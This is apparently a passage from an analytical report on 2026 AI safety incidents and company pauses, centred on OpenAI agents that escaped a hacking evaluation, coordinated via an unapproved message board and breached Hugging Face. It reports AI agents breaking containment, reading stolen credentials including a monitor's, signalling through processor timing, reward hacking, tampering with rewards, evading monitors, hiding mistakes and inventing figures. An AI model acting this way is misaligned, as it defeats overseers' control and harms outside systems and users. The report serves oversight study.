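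The Index has much the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it can't independently verify what companies report. It also can't see how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, an important part of containment. The "Current Harms" domain comes closest to measuring results, but one reviewer considered it "not a fully representative assessment". It also combines models' behaviour with company policies on privacy and military work.

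A stronger test would use a separate panel for each domain, hide the companies' names where possible, and give every panel the same access to internal records. It would also compare the grades with later events. The panel's evidence for Summer 2026 ended on 3 June, so later incidents can help show whether the grades predict how well companies control their systems.

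## Company reports on AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

By the end of September 2026, four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had reported AI agents leaving the environments meant to contain them: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google in September. These reports describe events rather than written policies, so they may show more directly than ratings whether a company's failures in training, containment and detection share a cause. OpenAI's account is especially useful because it gives dates for what staff knew and decided.

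### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action |
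| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of that service | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and told its developer about the flaw |
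| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

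Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a sign and failing to act on one are different failures, and OpenAI's timeline contains both. An internal team saw a warning sign in May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage never learned how important it was.

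On 27 June, the tool raised an alert, and the responders found the right evaluation and saw roughly what its agents were doing, but let it continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell why the responders didn't stop it. The on-call staff may have felt pressure to finish the tests, which would suggest an unwillingness to delay. Or they may have thought the activity was harmless, in which case they may have lacked security mindset, or just experience of agents behaving like this.

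By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had known about the message board for eight days, but the leaders in charge of the incident did not know it existed. They dealt with the compromise quickly, as an ordinary security breach. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents had internet access again less than 47 hours later. Staff had closed one route without working out why the agents were looking for routes, much as Larkfield's engineer noted the altered stock record and moved on.

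OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. In the post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

The response on 19 July was faster. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, though elsewhere in the report OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July. Even this shorter delay did harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Poor containment can therefore put detection at risk too, whatever the company's culture.

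### Failures on each subproblem

OpenAI's report contains failures on all five alignment subproblems, though it is much more detailed about training, containment and detection.

Agents sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software instead obtained the original and copied it, and the grader approved the result. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run. Some training tasks were also impossible because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach.

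The July evaluation had a similar problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The evaluation's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI could have checked this against its own results. But removing every unsolved task would have made the evaluation less useful, since a new model shows that it is more capable by solving tasks that earlier models couldn't. A better remedy is to reward agents for stopping and reporting that a task is broken, which OpenAI says it now does more widely.

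Part of the difficulty was specifying what the agents were allowed to do. OpenAI points out that users often want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had told them to stay within bounds. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes they carried this habit into new situations, using channels the company had never approved.

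Some of the containment failures were excusable, but others were basic. Agents got through partly by finding previously unknown flaws in the software service. But many separate workloads shared a single credential for that service by design, and the service could reach the internet. OpenAI removed the shared credential within about a day of the July outage, so removing it evidently wasn't hard. At least one weakness that agents used on 19 July was already public.

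OpenAI already had a good detection tool in its monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. The monitors covered many of its most important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after the incident with this behaviour in mind.

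OpenAI ran the evaluation without its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, but not to leave out monitors that don't block anything. Customers were better protected than OpenAI's own research systems. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Brundage and colleagues warned auditors about this kind of gap between products and internal systems.

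### Institution, capability or design

OpenAI told the news site Axios that its incidents happened because its security controls had been insufficient and its models had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

Faster progress is a reasonable explanation for what happened in May, because a test environment that held weaker agents could fail against stronger ones even if nobody had become careless. The explanation is less convincing for each later date. Staff knew by 27 June that agents were moving around the network, and by 5 July that somebody else had control of the software service, so the agents' abilities should no longer have been a surprise when the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

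A single design fault explains more, because the same service gave agents their software, a shared credential, somewhere to leave messages and a way to the internet. One failure then contributed to another. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the earlier one was available. The gap in containment had become part of their training, and what they learned from it made the next evaluation harder to contain. This is a direct link between subproblems, like the one from Larkfield's rules to its tests, and it could happen at an excellent company.

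However, the design fault doesn't explain OpenAI's other incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a further batch on 16 September. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, models hid their mistakes, invented earnings figures they couldn't find and uploaded files to public websites without asking. Only one of the incidents it describes involved the software service. The rest must have a broader cause, whether in OpenAI's training or in every developer's.

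The best evidence for an institutional cause came out on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives with concerns about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

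If this is accurate, it connects two of the four properties of a developer to one of the failures. The employees identified the missing safeguard in advance but had no power to require it, and the company was unwilling to delay. A fair test of institutional quality needs dated records of this kind, made before the outcome. However, the account is second-hand here, Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry, and the employees are anonymous, although the reporters saw the messages. Executives at a large AI company may also receive dozens of warnings a year, most of which come to nothing.

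Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left this autumn. He argues that the company deals with safety problems only when they emerge, and cites the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A failed kill switch is a different fault from a badly designed software service, so it adds a little to the case for a common cause. But people who resign over a company's culture are not a representative sample of those who worked there.

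There is fairly good evidence that a shared institutional failing explains the missing monitors and the way staff handled warnings. The evidence is weaker for containment, where one piece of software caused much of the damage, and weakest for training. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current leading models. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a more careful developer would have faced much the same problem and might only have noticed it sooner.

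### A mistake OpenAI and Anthropic shared

OpenAI had disclosed a different failure in May 2026. A new automated check found that graders had seen the model's chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite OpenAI's policy against grading it. OpenAI had this policy because a model rewarded or penalised for its chain of thought may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes monitors that read it less reliable. OpenAI found no clear harm to monitoring but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

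As with the monitoring gap that came to light in July, OpenAI had a sensible precaution but had not made sure it applied everywhere. A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, goes further and blames short-sightedness for a series of failures at the company. One of its examples is the garbled reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company never explained. But a list of one company's failures can't show that the company is unusual.

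Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same mistake at Anthropic, which exposed the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. It was at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic, so the company already had a reason to check. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

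Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index, and both failed at an easy precaution, so the mistake is weak evidence of differences between developers. Redwood Research doesn't consider it typical even of Anthropic, because Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its safety case and probably takes more care with what it does rely on. That fits the limited-attention model better than the idea that a developer is equally careful about everything.

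Redwood Research also praised OpenAI in the same article for seemingly avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI had made it too. A company may have a clean record only because it hasn't looked for mistakes. OpenAI deserves some credit for its automated check, which found an error that made the company look worse.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The four companies that reported agents leaving their test environments also have the four highest overall scores in the Summer 2026 Index, from Anthropic's 2.66 to Meta's 1.32. If better institutions prevented such incidents, we would expect the reports to come from lower-scoring companies. If the other five companies had no incidents and the four were a random selection from the nine, the chance that they would be exactly the top four is 1 in 126.

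These reports don't show that good safety practices cause escapes. Companies near the top may have more capable agents, and they test them more. The five lower-ranked companies got a D− or an F for risk assessment, and a developer that never tests hacking ability can't have an agent leave such a test. Companies with high grades also tend to disclose more, since disclosure counts toward the grades. Incidents at the other five may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

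Reputation doesn't distinguish the four companies from one another either. Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, yet both reported incidents. This is some evidence for a cause shared across the industry, such as tests designed for weaker agents, or competition that makes every company hurry. It isn't evidence that the four are equally careful, because a count of incidents leaves out how many tests each company ran, how serious each incident was and how long it lasted.

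Meta's and Google's cases both involved the contractor Irregular, an AI security company. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the contractor is a coupling factor, but it links different developers instead of one developer's protections. If Larkfield and its rivals all hire the same company to contain their agents, one fault at that company can affect all of them at once, and the failures will cluster by contractor instead of by developer.

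The shared contractor also makes the Meta and Google cases only partly independent. Still, a developer that hires a contractor remains responsible for checking its work. A rigorous developer would try to break out of the contractor's test environment before putting its own agent inside, and records of whether Meta and Google did this would be better evidence about each company than the incidents themselves.

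### Speed of detection, disclosure and repair

If strong agents can get out of almost any company's test environment, companies may differ mainly in what happens after an escape. Disclosure dates alone are not enough to compare the four companies. Anthropic reported nine days after OpenAI, and Meta six days after Anthropic, but a late report could mean slow detection, slow disclosure or a later incident. OpenAI's announcement may also have prompted the others to search their records, which would partly explain how quickly they reported.

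Hugging Face is a more direct comparison, since it was dealing with the same agents. Its security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. When OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It published its post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's. But Hugging Face was monitoring live systems that its customers depended on, and OpenAI also protected its customer products better than its research.

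OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in one day after finding the evidence, but the victim had already gone public. The company was much slower to disclose problems that no outsider knew about. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of the incidents disclosed on 16 September. OpenAI had found some on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, so the delays were 114, 69 and 38 days. These incidents were less serious, which may excuse some of the wait, and OpenAI had planned to publish such cases in batches. Under its new process, it promises to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Outsiders will be able to check the time between discovery and disclosure, provided that OpenAI records the discovery date honestly.

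Repairs were uneven. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. It has since made substantial changes besides the pauses in training that followed. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June and that the booster contractor's engineers faced before Challenger's launch. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

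By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had also begun training its most advanced models without live internet access, requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and having its strongest models try repeatedly to break out. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run.

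These reforms could test the common-cause claim. If giving staff clearer authority to stop work improves the whole institution, problems unrelated to internet access, such as models inventing data, should also decline. But OpenAI changed its network, monitors, training and rules at about the same time, so it would be hard to attribute a general improvement to any one change.

Other news from the autumn suggests the opposite. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. All three say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three also warned that their former colleagues had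 become afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI could lose early warnings like those its internal team had in May, however good its monitors become.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. That had not happened by 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is reassuring about METR, but it doesn't show why the three were dismissed.

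### Gaps in the record

Almost everything known about the decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report, but according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings of May, June and 5 July and the response from 19 July onwards, so it is much more useful for studying how the agents behaved than how managers did.

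OpenAI's response also looked worse as more details came out. OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident on 21 July, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The announcement did not mention any earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed those in its August report, and the employees' emails to executives became public only through the press in September. OpenAI was still investigating in July and may not yet have known about the signals from May. But anyone who rated its response in the first week would have rated it too highly, and the same may be true of companies whose first account is still the only one.

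Companies may not be legally required to report these failures. According to The Next Web, the European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only. Companies can therefore largely decide which of these failures to make public, and a developer with a poor safety culture would probably reveal fewer.

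The most important missing figures are about tests in which nothing went wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows how many hacking evaluations each developer ran in 2026, how many alerts they produced, or how often staff were right to let an evaluation continue after an alert. The decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the evaluation run on 27 June would look like an unlucky mistake if they had correctly dismissed hundreds of similar alerts, but would be much harder to defend if this was the first alert of its kind.

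## Pauses, withdrawn releases and safety authority inside AI companies

OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June 2026, but within two months the company had stopped much more valuable work. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times that year. These decisions are better evidence of willingness to delay than a written policy, because each one required the company to give something up. They also give some idea of who inside a company can stop its work.

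### Eight decisions to slow down

The most detailed accounts come from the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of the decisions concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. A training environment is a set of these tasks with their tools and rewards.

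| When (2026) | Decision | Prompted by | Subproblems affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards part of a training run for Claude Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking | Training | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | Training, detection | About a month without changes |
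| April to early summer | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | More capable models and heavier internal use of agents | Containment, detection | Most new product features on hold |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Training, detection, containment | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
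| August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Tests of hacking ability | Training, detection, containment | Delays to development and release |
| August | Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments | The break-ins it disclosed on 30 July | Detection, containment | Several weeks for those environments |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reaching the live internet | Detection, containment | Up to 11 days, and one model abandoned |
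| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Training | A planned October release |

None of these decisions stopped all work at a company. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's summer pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest run until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer.

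The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised its behaviour.

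Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the rest afterwards, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

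The two OpenAI pauses total at most 25 days, about 7% of a year. That is far less than Yudkowsky's optimistic minimum for the extra time needed to make a new kind of system secure, though this comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose security work continued after training resumed.

OpenAI has said much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in late September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it respected such limits far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that gave the models an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. If the report is right, this improvement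 didn't carry over reliably to the next version.

Only three of the eight decisions were direct responses to a break-in or escape. The other five followed tests, monitoring or a forecast of danger, though two of them came while OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic made its first three decisions before it knew that its models had broken into anything.

### Several problems in one pause

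If Larkfield postponed its launch by two weeks, the graders could recheck old purchases while the testers simulated an epidemic and the security engineers closed the route to suppliers. OpenAI used its summer pause in roughly this way. To contain its models, it isolated programs that run model-written code and redesigned its network so that one compromised service should not give access to the internet. To detect problems, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It also applied its alignment techniques to more stages of training and improved the reward models meant to discourage unsafe behaviour.

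OpenAI gave the other two subproblems less attention. It required more evidence of good behaviour before large runs, which may help with new situations, but it announced no comparable work on specifying what agents may do.

OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring takes roughly one extra unit of computing for every five that the monitored models use, and this overhead continues after a pause ends. The overhead may explain why a company in a hurry would leave some evaluations unmonitored. But OpenAI required the wider monitoring within about a month of tracing the break-in to its own agents, so it evidently already knew how to do this and had not made it a priority before July.

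Anthropic's April freeze also helped with more than one problem. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them, and had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze, one group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' creators tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

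To find out what those flaws could do, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The model did not misbehave as much before this training, so the flawed environments were probably the cause.

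The experiment is limited because another AI model simulated all the systems under attack and the training contained far more opportunities to cheat than a normal run would. Anthropic also has an interest in a result that makes its quality control look valuable, although it says flawed environments are not the only cause of misalignment.

If the result holds, careless checking of training tasks would produce agents that are harder to contain and monitor. A company could then fail at several alignment subproblems together even if only one of its teams was careless. Willingness to delay would still matter, because the freeze gave staff time to find the flaws, but the failures would share a cause in how the model was trained rather than in a company-wide attitude.

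Anthropic's largest effort shows that delaying other work and giving safety staff authority are not enough, even together, to prevent failures. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide programme to harden its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Researchers and product engineers moved to security work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Few companies give safety staff that much power. Yet Anthropic admits that the programme missed evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors, and its models got out through a contractor's environment.

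OpenAI's September incident shows that a developer can succeed at one subproblem and fail at another in the same episode. The reward signal worked, but containment failed despite a summer of security work. OpenAI had at least written down its assumptions, as Yudkowsky recommends. Its safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company had a clear reason to stop.

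OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

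The summer pause gave OpenAI's engineers time, but they didn't yet know where all the holes in the filter were. OpenAI later decided to train without live internet access, which removes the need to find every hole. This may make another subproblem harder, because a model trained only on stored pages could behave differently on the live web.

### Weaker pledges and more pauses

Companies loosened their advance promises to pause in the same year that they paused most often. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

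Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute adds that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so they were unlikely to be lenient.

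The case for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to careless ones. If any one developer can cause the harm, a pause by the best developer does little to reduce the danger from the worst. Anthropic says it has slowed down within its own company, but it thinks governments and companies must coordinate to slow down the whole industry. It says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to do this as soon as possible.

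This argument is a problem because almost every leading company can use it. A pledge that lapses when the race is close offers no protection when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If each company waits for its rivals to stop first, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer to.

Anthropic now also publishes goals for its safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The roadmap says that many of the goals will need people in different departments to work together. Such goals could lead to progress on several subproblems at once. But they constrain a company less than a pledge to pause, because a company that misses a public goal faces embarrassment but doesn't have to stop.

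Anthropic continued to accept some delays even as it loosened its pledge. It discarded three days of training in the same month that it rewrote its policy, and began its month-long freeze soon afterwards. These delays were small compared with halting development, so the loosened pledge and the delays may both reflect a company that will slow down to fix problems but not give up its competitive position.

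In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model until the right safeguards were in place, because tests could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, a written commitment, required this. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI noted at the time, so the decision rested on what the model might do. But the break-in had come to light only three weeks earlier, and it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have applied the rule as strictly without it.

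OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates back to 2023 and that models are now reaching its once-hypothetical thresholds. Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which a change that follows new evidence about danger suggests learning, and one that follows competitors suggests drift. OpenAI's rewrite seems to follow new evidence, while Anthropic's February condition is explicitly about competitors. But the timing of a change is a poor guide to its content, and OpenAI could respond to real evidence by writing a more permissive rule.

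### Who can stop work at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

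Nobody disputes that senior researchers now handle hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement separately, and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Whether the team still exists therefore depends partly on what counts as a team. The clearest loss is a leader with no other responsibility. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

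OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI more intelligent than humans, and publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received the promised resources. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", a charge The Next Web repeats. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher as saying that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by that August.

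OpenAI later dissolved its AGI readiness team as well. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company closed that team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team had promoted OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. The *Financial Times* reported in August that repeated reorganisation had frustrated staff.

This testimony agrees with the later account of executives who rejected two employees' request for better monitoring. The unkept promises about computing power and the ignored warnings about monitoring both suggest that safety staff could give advice but could not make their companies follow it. However, most of the witnesses had left or spoke anonymously, and satisfied employees rarely contact reporters. A survey like the one at American nuclear plants, using the same questions at every AI company, would be much better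 evidence than resignations.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety duties across teams. A central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may not know the models as well as the people who build them. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Coral's argument against relying on an outside adviser also supports this.

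The opposing argument is that people inside a product team depend on its managers and share its deadlines. NASA's safety staff were in this position before both shuttle accidents. Dividing responsibility by subject may also leave no one responsible for a danger that falls between subjects. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved hacking, reward hacking and agents that cooperated without permission. Jain could catch such gaps because the separate leaders all report to her, but she has many other duties.

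The better arrangement probably depends on the subproblem. A veto does little for specification and training, so Larkfield would benefit from putting careful people among the product staff who do that work. Stopping a launch or cutting off an agent takes a single decision, but product managers may resent it, so somebody who doesn't work for them should make it. A company could do both by putting specialists in every team and giving a separate office the power to halt work.

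OpenAI has also begun to write safety authority into its procedures. It says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and the new 30-minute rule for severe alerts likewise makes stopping the default. Rules like these help because nobody has to convince a manager first. But someone still has to decide whether an alert is false. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

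The Next Web suggested judging OpenAI's new structure by whether the company announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard in September, because it disclosed both the escape and the pause. But the company was already under scrutiny when it did so. The announcement came only hours after OpenAI had said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

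### Lasting traits or responses to events

A company's willingness to delay can change within months. OpenAI's increased so much after a scandal that a rating of the company from June would have been badly out of date by October. In early July, it resumed hacking evaluations two days after finding that someone had taken control of an internal service. In September, it stopped nearly all work on its most capable models because an agent had reached a chatbot. It also reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour, after earlier failing to pursue several anomalies.

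OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. This is partly true, because Astra's test results would have called for stricter controls anyway. OpenAI had also paused access to an internal model earlier in 2026 after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. It wrote new tests, strengthened the model's safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. That pause was much less disruptive than the later ones because few people were using the model.

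Anthropic's record looks more like a lasting trait. It accepted three costly interruptions between February and early summer, when no public incident forced it to. But it described them in detail only on 31 August, after its own break-ins had become public and it had strong reason to point out its earlier care. It also had commercial motives for some of the work, because stronger security protects a valuable model from theft.

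Rivals' influence on these decisions is more complicated than the companies' pledges suggest. Only days before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so pausing was a commercial risk for OpenAI. On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so its pause had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement. A company's public position on slowing down can evidently differ from what it is doing.

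Governments seem to have had less effect. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing companies to slow down in September, but that President Trump thought fears about AI were overblown and said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". White House pressure therefore probably didn't cause OpenAI's pause that month. Fear of future regulation, lawsuits or lost customers may still have played a part.

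Willingness to delay could be a common cause even if it rises and falls with events. Successes and failures would then cluster over time within one company as well as between companies. After July, OpenAI increased its efforts on training, detection and containment together, as would be expected from a common cause. But Anthropic tightened its controls in the same weeks after similar incidents, which suggests that some of the change came from events affecting the whole industry. Effort is also easier to observe than success, and OpenAI's containment failed again in September.

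Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. A pause would be most informative if it came in a quiet month, in response to an ambiguous warning, while competitors kept training. Anthropic's April freeze is the closest example so far.
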